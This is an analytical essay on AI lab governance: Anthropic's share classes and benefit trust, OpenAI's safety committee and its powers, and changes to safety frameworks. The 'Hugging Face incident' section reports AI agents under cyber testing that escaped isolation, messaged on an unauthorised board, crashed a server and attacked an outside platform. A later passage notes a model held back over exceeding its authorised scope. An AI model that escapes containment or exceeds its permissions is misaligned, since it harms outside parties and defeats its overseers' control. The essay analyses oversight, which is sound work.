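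Anthropic had to amend its certificate again to create new share classes for the listing. If the amended certificate keeps the tie-break, any vacancy among the trust's directors still gives the chief executive a deciding vote. If it doesn't, neither side can change the existing rules when the board splits three to three. The trust can avoid both outcomes by agreeing in advance on a replacement for each of its directors.

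### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, with five classes of stock, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Only Class A is for public investors.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
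| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Founder LLC's single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. These matters include electing every director whom the trust does not elect. The Class F share's percentage of votes and the trust's percentage of board seats cannot be added together, because they apply to different decisions.

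Founder LLC's seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, so any four members can direct it, but some decisions need a larger majority.

The founders can therefore outvote people who own far more of the company than they do. Financial Express listed between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and other stock awards. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. If those shares are about 5%, then there are roughly 17 billion shares in all, and the seven founders have about 10% of the company and any four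 of them about 6%.

The founders' stake in Anthropic will probably shrink. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. Founders who have given away most of their stock have less to gain personally from a rushed release, but they also lose less if they run the company badly, and stockholders cannot vote them out.

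If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, provided enough of those holders vote. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless someone abstains, but if one leaves, the remaining six can split three to three. Public investors then decide, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements privately.

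Dario Amodei needs three other founders to direct the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) cites documents filed with the prospectus showing that two charities have given him permanent proxies over their shares. These extra votes make little difference, because even with them his total is only about 1% higher than the average for the other founders.

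The four-vote requirement restrains a chief executive who acts alone, but it is a weaker check on one whose colleagues tend to agree with him. The Straits Times reported that the seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since. Two of them are siblings, and all seven helped build the company. They may well see a proposed governance change the same way.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450 days begin, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it and the founders' power ends, according to Libnanews. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Until then, departures concentrate power among the founders who stay. With three left, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote.

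Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors the trust does not choose, and the trust will keep its majority. The board will also divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer of Class A shares would therefore need several annual elections to replace all the non-trust directors, and would still not control the board.

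### Where the trust and the founders can block each other

The Class F share does not let the founders rewrite the certificate alone. The board must propose any amendment, so directors elected by the trust can block one if they hold a majority of the occupied seats. The founders can also block an amendment, because it needs a majority of the stockholder vote. Neither side could, for example, remove the public benefit from the certificate without the other's support.

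The founders may be able to do more through the bylaws, since Delaware lets stockholders amend them without the board's approval. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders could amend them unless Anthropic's certificate requires a larger majority. Adding board seats this way would not let them outnumber the trust's directors, because the trust elects a majority of the authorised seats, however many there are.

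The founders also have influence over who joins the board. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having only independent directors on its nominating committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express. Amodei's seat does not give her control over the trust's choices, but if the trustees relied on the committee for candidates, some of the names would come from management.

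### What employees vote on

Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. The shares have no economic value, and the registration statement limits their votes to "certain limited matters". The most important of these appears to be overruling the trust, which Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do together.

Zvi found that the company allots Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock that employees have pledged to charity, rather than giving each employee one vote. Someone who joined early, received valuable stock and pledged much of it can therefore outvote many newer colleagues. Staff who pledge money to charity may care more than average about the company's mission. They may also want the stock to keep its value until the charities sell it.

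The employees' votes are less independent than the trustees' because employees work for the founders, who influence their pay and promotion. Rijo reports that holders lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, so an employee who leaves for a rival in protest also loses the vote. Class E shares also disappear when the Class F share does, so employees have a formal say over the trust only while the founders have one.

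### Who can end the trust

Anthropic has described two ways to change the trust. Normally, the trustees agree on a change with either the board or the other stockholders. Under the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

The certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. loops found a provision for converting Class T stock into ordinary shares, but conversion required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. An earlier certificate also required three quarters of the board to approve amendments affecting the trust. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

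Anthropic made the agreement public later that month. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the documents filed on October 26. Libnanews confirms that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, and Zvi concludes that the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust. These readings suggest that neither the founders nor public investors alone can abolish the trust. The trustees do not have a final veto either.

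Press reports have put the majority needed to end the trust at 85% of voting power. Anthropic's 2023 description gave no figure, and the effect of a percentage threshold depends on which shares count. The example below assumes that ending the trust takes 85% of all votes, with 50.1% going to the founders' Class F share and 49.9% to all Class A shares, as on general matters. It also assumes that no other class votes separately.

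| Votes in favour of ending the trust | Share of all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class F alone | 50.1% | Fails |
| All Class A shares, without Class F | 49.9% | Fails |
| Class F and 60% of Class A | 80.0% | Fails |
| Class F and 70% of Class A | 85.0% | Succeeds, just |
| 80% of Class A, with the founders deadlocked and Class F following the Class A split | 80.0% | Fails |

The founders could block an attempt to end the trust, but could not end it without about 70% of the Class A votes. On the estimate above, they hold at least a tenth of the Class A shares themselves. If they voted all of these in favour, they would still need roughly two thirds of the remaining Class A votes. Other investors with just over 30% of Class A could stop them.

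Low turnout would make it harder still. If the 85% applies to all existing votes, not voting has the same effect as voting no. If three quarters of Class A votes were cast, the founders would need about 93% of the votes cast. Many small investors do not vote, so the founders would depend heavily on large investment funds.

Under these assumptions, the trust would be hard for anyone to remove. If Class E votes count instead of Class A votes, as Zvi's reading suggests, the founders would need support from employees they manage, and a fund opposed to the change could do nothing to stop it. The trust would then be well protected from investors but much less so from a leadership team popular with its staff.

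The Class T share could also pass to someone else. The Standard reports that Anthropic has planned for this in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, even if the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission. But the MPower case suggests that those provisions mostly protect directors who want to put the mission first, and they would do little to restrain directors chosen by such a holder.

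### Whether anyone should be able to remove a guardian

The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter argue that a mission guardian whom investors cannot remove is bad for both investors and the mission. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation has lasting power to appoint the directors. Fortune (2026) reports that Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's model is better because a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate its trust, but they do not think it has resolved the tension between profit and purpose.

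A guardian with no money at stake can make a mistake that is expensive for investors and keep its position. Investors who expect this will pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them. A company that raises less money also has less to spend on its mission, and its leaders have a reason to look for ways around the guardian. Fried thinks OpenAI could do this if its structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable price, and he told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

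Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, as a cautionary case. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement protected the brand's social mission by creating an independent board that Unilever could not simply dismiss. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling in the territories. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. In a second lawsuit, in 2024, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of trying to silence it.

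The case supports part of the argument. Unilever and the independent board spent years in dispute, and neither could get rid of the other. But the board failed to stop the sale, despite its permanent position. The lesson for Anthropic is also limited, because Unilever owned the company and ran the business, while the independent board had powers over one brand. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the directors of the whole company, so it has less need to go to court when it disagrees with management.

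There is also some evidence that investors will accept weak voting rights and do not always lose by doing so. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with several share classes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class lagged by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the better returns, since stronger companies may find it easier to impose such voting structures. A founder with a large shareholding is also in a different position from a trustee who owns no shares.

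Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Zvi, with the trust already in place. Fried and Reiter could reasonably answer that those investors were relying on their power to terminate the trust. The listing tests their argument more directly, because public investors can see that they have little power over the founders or the trust. But a high share price would mostly reflect Anthropic's growth, so it could not settle the question.

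Critics have also argued that the trust may have too little power. The online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. If stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust, the trustees could act only if no one with enough votes objected. Such a trust would be least useful when profit and safety conflict most. The essay adds that weak drafting could unintentionally leave the trustees without practical power, and that OpenAI had already shown how far real power can differ from the written rules.

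Some of this criticism has lost force. Since the essay appeared, the trust has gained the power to elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic has filed the agreement whose absence was one of the essay's complaints. A high threshold for removing the trust also threatens it much less than a simple majority would. Under the 85% example, investors would need the founders' support to remove the trust, and the founders would need the support of most investors.

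A removable trust can also be useful because ending it would take a public campaign, in which the leaders would have to explain why they wanted to be rid of their overseer. Trustees could use the time before the vote to change directors or warn regulators. Most of this benefit would disappear if the trust agreement allowed the founders and a few large Class E holders to act quickly and in private. Anthropic could add some protection by requiring several months' public notice before any failsafe vote.

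Fried and Reiter are right that somebody needs a way to correct a bad guardian, but the critics are right that the people a guardian oversees should not have that power. Investors were a plausible choice because they are separate from management, though they also have the most to gain from removing a cautious trust. If the founders and employees now hold that power instead, Anthropic has protected the trust from financial pressure but left it exposed to the company's own leaders. To check a leader who wants to weaken oversight, the trust needs protection from leaders more than from investors.

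A better rule would require consent from at least two groups with different interests, such as a large majority of outside Class A holders and a large majority of employees, with the founders' votes excluded. Anthropic could still correct the trust if it had clearly failed, but a chief executive could not change it by persuading only colleagues.

### Companies where one person holds the votes

Meta has no comparable trust. Mark Zuckerberg's high-vote shares give him a majority of the votes, so other stockholders cannot elect a director or pass a proposal over his opposition. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares his position with that of Anthropic's founders. Amodei has less control than Zuckerberg, however, because he has to persuade three others, and even with their support he cannot elect most of the board.

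Musk has similar power over xAI through SpaceX. He set xAI up as a Nevada public benefit corporation, which gave it a formal commitment to public benefit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI had no guardian with a veto, who could have blocked the change or at least made it public.

DeepMind's founders sought more independence after selling their company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. In the following years, DeepMind's leaders tried to get a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

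DeepMind had little leverage by then because Google already owned it and paid for its research, and the founders could not offer the laboratory to another buyer. They would have had much more leverage before the sale, when they could have made a trust with its own share a condition of the deal. Anthropic's founders created their trust while they still controlled the company, so investors who bought in later had to accept it.

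At these companies, directors can still object to a governance change, resign over it or refuse to approve it. They owe a fiduciary duty to the company even if one person can replace them. Stockholders can sue when a controlling owner benefits at the company's expense, for example through an unfair deal between two businesses he controls. But courts usually leave decisions about products and safety to the board, so a lawsuit is a poor way to challenge a decision to weaken a safety framework.

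Most of the pressure on these leaders therefore has to come from outside the stockholder vote. Meta's settlement over children's safety, for example, came only after years of pressure from activist shareholders. A settlement that late can compensate people for some of the harm and change how a company behaves, but it cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model.

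## Board committees that can stop a model's release

A company can also give a few directors the power to stop a model's release. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay or halt a release without dismissing the chief executive or winning a stockholder vote. Its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays. But its members may hear too late about dangers that arise during testing, and the nonprofit's board can change its membership.

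### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, after two well-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company earlier that month. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI to its intended goals. OpenAI also disbanded the team (Carrier Management, 2024).

At first, OpenAI's committee could only advise the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman. Five senior employees were also members. Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. According to OpenAI, he was still a member when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined.

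The board reorganized the committee in September 2024, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Kolter became chair. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, stayed on, while Altman, Taylor and the employees left. According to OpenAI's announcement, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would hold the power to delay releases "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone.

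The October 2025 restructuring agreements greatly strengthened the committee's power to stop a release. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so executives cannot overcome an objection just by showing that the model passed the company's tests.

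### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, instead of balancing interests as usual. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

Suppose delaying a model's release by two months would cost OpenAI $3 billion, and tests suggest a small chance that the model could help someone attack a power grid. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the money against the danger and defend either decision, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore what the delay would cost stockholders.

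A director could still present financial concerns as an argument about the mission, by claiming that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule does not clearly forbid such reasoning, and a court would struggle to tell whether the director believed it. The rule probably does more to protect directors who want to delay a release than to make reluctant directors delay one.

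Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*OpenAI*, November 2025) that the rule could also help stockholders who want to sue the company for neglecting safety. They would still have to meet the 2% ownership threshold to sue.

### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's employees test a model first. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from different parts of the company, then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards to management, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Executives brief the board committee on the results before a major release. The committee can approve the release, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or stop the release.

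The restructuring agreements call for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The contract is meant to make the committee's decision binding. If executives released a model against that decision, the Foundation could sue under the contract or remove the company's directors.

The briefing is the weak point because management prepares it. Kolter has a second source of information, since he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive and any other safety information they get. But an employee's warning that never reaches the company's board will not reach Kolter this way either.

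OpenAI has not published the contract, or the written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the board set out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many votes the committee needs to stop a release, or whether a single member can demand an emergency review.

They also do not know how OpenAI defines "safety and security". The phrase surely covers a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers a military contract or a decision to take computing power away from a safety team. Whitmer sees at least an argument that the committee can define its own scope, which would make its members very powerful. But if management defines the phrase more narrowly, it may never bring the harder cases to the committee.

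### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes the court transcript. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or data had also caused a delay on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

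This is sworn testimony, and the critics who made it public had no reason to flatter the committee. But Kolter was describing his own committee's record, and he is not known to have given the models' names, the reasons for the delays or their length. Without those details, readers can't tell a two-day wait for a missing test result from a two-month halt over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

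Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A committee member can delay a launch by asking for a missing result, without having to prove that the model is dangerous or win a vote. This works only if members know enough to notice what is missing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, which happened during internal testing.

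OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop the tests, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised internal board since May 12. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber tests on July 7, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16.

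The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about these events before the attack. If nobody did, the committee lacked the information it needed to act, and a stronger veto would not have helped. If its members knew and let the tests continue, they made a bad decision or lacked the expertise to see the danger. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. That is appropriate if the members were never told, but if they knew, they are partly reviewing their own conduct.

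The committee probably had the authority to step in. The restructuring agreements let it oversee safety practices in model development as well as deployment, and its approval right covers company actions on safety and security, not just releases. But in its published procedure, OpenAI promises the committee only a briefing before major releases and regular reports on current and future models. Nothing published requires an urgent report when a test goes wrong.

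OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The committee needs a way to intervene in the first two stages. If a model gains unauthorised internet access during a test, OpenAI could require staff to tell every committee member within 24 hours and keep the test off until the committee agrees to restart it. A similar rule for agents communicating between isolated environments could have involved the committee weeks before the attack.

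Such a rule should be narrow. OpenAI must get many security alerts that turn out to be harmless, and part-time directors who received all of them would soon stop reading. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had begun to treat some of these warnings as normal. If a short list of events always went to the committee, staff would not have to decide whether those events were worth reporting.

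### Part-time members without staff

The committee's members are part-time directors with other jobs. Whitmer warned in 2025 that leaving the work to four volunteers would be "a big failure mode", and called for them to have their own staff. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. Whitmer co-wrote that report, so the two criticisms are not independent.

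OpenAI's main answer is that the company has the safety staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. Kolter described OpenAI's safety teams in court, and Lopatto and Field (2026), in their coverage of his testimony, put the number of people working on safety at about 200. Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the work of two dissolved teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

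The 200 people in the research operation work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. The Foundation does not need to copy the whole research operation. Even a few analysts who reported only to the committee could have asked each week which monitors were switched on.

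The committee probably already has a right to this help. Under the restructuring agreements, the company must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The lack of visible staff therefore seems to result more from a choice by the Foundation's directors than from a legal obstacle.

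### Directors on both boards

When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards in July, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. D'Angelo's company, Quora, also buys from OpenAI through its chatbot service, Poe.

A director on both boards can vote to halt a release at one meeting and have to discuss the lost revenue at another. The mission-only rule eases this conflict because it imposes the same duty on safety questions in both meetings. OpenAI must also train these directors every year to keep their duties separate, although one of the trainers is its own chief compliance officer.

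Sharing directors does help keep the committee informed, because members who sit on the company's board hear its news directly. A fully separate committee might struggle to get documents. It is probably best to have one or two committee members on the company's board and most outside it.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The Foundation took a step toward this in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

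His appointment gave the Foundation a second director outside the company's board, which the restructuring agreements required by late October 2026. It fits the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which call for two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's wording is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could require someone already on the board in 2025 to give up a seat at the company.

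In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

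He has kept speaking publicly. At a lecture in Toronto in November, he told the audience that most of them would probably die in an accident caused by AI, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. He gave the Hugging Face attack as one example of the danger. He was speaking for himself, so the lecture is not evidence of what the committee has decided. It does suggest that he would be hard to silence, and if he resigned in protest, the publicity could harm OpenAI more than a lost vote would.

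Christiano's formal power is limited, however. If the four earlier members have all stayed, the committee now has five, and three of them also sit on the company's board. Assuming a majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need one of those three to vote with them to stop a release. Christiano also serves part-time. He runs a research nonprofit and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

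### Astra and the release that OpenAI shelved

Just before Christiano joined, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its riskiest models to date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, called it the first model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

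The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA carried in Ukrainian. Its members presumably approved Astra, but the public does not know what evidence they saw or what conditions they set. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

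At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* doesn't mention the committee.

The committee may have asked for this delay. Executives may also have delayed the release themselves because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the veto had an effect without being used. Or the safety staff may have made the decision without considering the committee. The decision reflects well on OpenAI's process in each case, but it cannot count as a third formal delay.

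OpenAI could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing a short record after each major release. The record could give the date of the briefing, how many times the committee asked for more information, and the result of the vote, without revealing any security details. Kolter has already disclosed some of this information in court.

### Who can change the committee

The committee can stop the company from releasing a model, but that power does not protect it from the Foundation's board, which created the committee by resolution and, under ordinary Delaware rules, can change it the same way. The restructuring agreements add some protection by stating that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum alone, so abolishing the power outright would probably break the agreement.

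The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice for a change of control or mission but sets no minimum for changes to the committee, so the board could give notice the day before it votes.

Changing the members may be easier still. Suppose the committee votes three to two to delay a model. The Foundation's board could then add two members who favour release, and the next vote would be four to three for release, with no change to the committee's powers. Kolter is not secure as chair either, because the memorandum named him only for the date of the restructuring. His successor only has to be another Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

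| What a leader could target | How the committee could lose it | Present protection at OpenAI | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Foundation's board narrows the meaning of "safety and security" | A promise that the power to halt releases will continue; advance notice to California of material changes | Consent from the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board |
| Membership | The board adds friendly members or replaces the chair | The chair cannot sit on the company's board | Fixed terms, removal only for cause, and a majority from outside the company's board |
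| Budget and staff | The Foundation never asks for enough help | The Foundation's board decides disputes over what the company must provide | A guaranteed budget, and staff whom the committee hires itself |
| Information | Executives leave incidents out of their briefings | The chair receives what the company's directors receive | Automatic incident reports and direct access to staff and test logs |

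Committee members could refuse to approve any release until the board restored their powers or staff. They would have to justify this on safety grounds, which could be easy if the committee had just lost the people who check test results. But the board could replace the members before the next launch. Refusing works best if members can go public quickly and the chief executive badly needs a release that month.

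Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so a safety and risk committee there would have to belong to the company's own board. Its members would have to weigh stockholders' financial interests along with safety, unless Anthropic's certificate contained a rule like OpenAI's. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust could protect the committee by replacing any directors it had elected who voted to weaken it. OpenAI's committee has clearer powers, but it depends more on the goodwill of the Foundation's board, because no comparable body elects the Foundation's directors.

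OpenAI could write the stronger protections into the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Since the Foundation's board can probably amend that certificate alone, the new clause would have to require a separate consent before the board could remove it. The directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are the obvious people to give that consent, as long as the other directors cannot vote them out first.

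The Foundation still needs a way to replace committee members who judge models badly, so a waiting period would be safer than a permanent ban on changes. If the board had to announce any change to the committee's powers or membership 60 days in advance, the committee would keep its veto in the meantime and its members could explain their objections in public.

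## Changing safety policies and teams without a vote

Other people in the company may be free to rewrite the standards that a safety committee applies. Executives can often weaken a safety framework or close a safety team without a stockholder vote, although the frameworks set some limits. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required large developers to publish and explain major changes to their frameworks.

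### Who can amend a safety framework

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can object to a change but cannot veto it.

OpenAI has two frameworks with different rules. Under the main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but "the CEO or a person designated by them" makes the final decision. That executive also appoints the group's members and chair. The group cannot "filibuster", meaning executives can decide without it.

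The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, puts the company's legal department in charge of updates. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" rather than for approval.

| Framework | Who proposes or reviews changes | Who decides | When the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the trust advises | The board | By the day the change takes effect, with a changelog |
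| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group reviews | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group or any of several executives propose | Legal department runs the process; the committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material updates | Within 30 days after a material update, with reasons |

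The Safety and Security Committee may have more power over these documents than either gives it. The October 2025 restructuring agreements call for the committee to have a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and loosening a safety framework looks like such an action. But the Preparedness Framework predates those agreements, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it to include the committee's new powers. The committee could settle the matter by announcing, before any dispute, that it expects every loosening to require its approval.

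Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* three times since May 2024, according to its list of versions, most recently in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The company is clearer about who approves releases, which is the job of an internal Launch Review forum (Google, 2026). Google's management has no mission guardian to consult before it changes the framework.

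### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", whatever its competitors did. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. The new promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

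Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model without adequate safeguards, and a company with weaker safeguards is two months from finishing its own. The old policy required Anthropic to stop, but the new one lets it continue. Anthropic would still have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, a public assessment now required every three to six months.

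Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Critics reply that the old pledge was plainly unconditional. If Anthropic had meant to stop only when others did, it could have written that in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause is also most useful under commercial pressure, which is when the new policy is most likely to release Anthropic from it.

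The timing strengthens the critics' case, because Anthropic rewrote the policy just as its models were approaching one of the policy's thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to show how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk for its newest model anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

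The collective action argument is a good reason not to pause alone indefinitely, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge before the problem arose. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and added an exception that required the trustees' consent. In Anthropic's favour, a company that gives up a promise openly and in advance misleads fewer people than one that breaks it while racing competitors.

Anthropic published the new policy, its reasons and a changelog, but publicity did not stop the change. The rules required the board's approval and the trustees' advice, but Anthropic's version log does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees said. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April, two months after the decision, so the trustees had less influence over it than they would have had then. Employees had no formal role, though one who had helped develop the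 idea of such policies publicly defended the change.

The trustees did gain some power from the rewrite. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. In April, Anthropic let the trustees request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. However, these powers are part of the policy, so the board could remove them and would only have to consult the trustees first.

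### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI had loosened its Preparedness Framework before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Experts disagreed about the revision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the revision's attention to models that act against their developers' intentions, but judged that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

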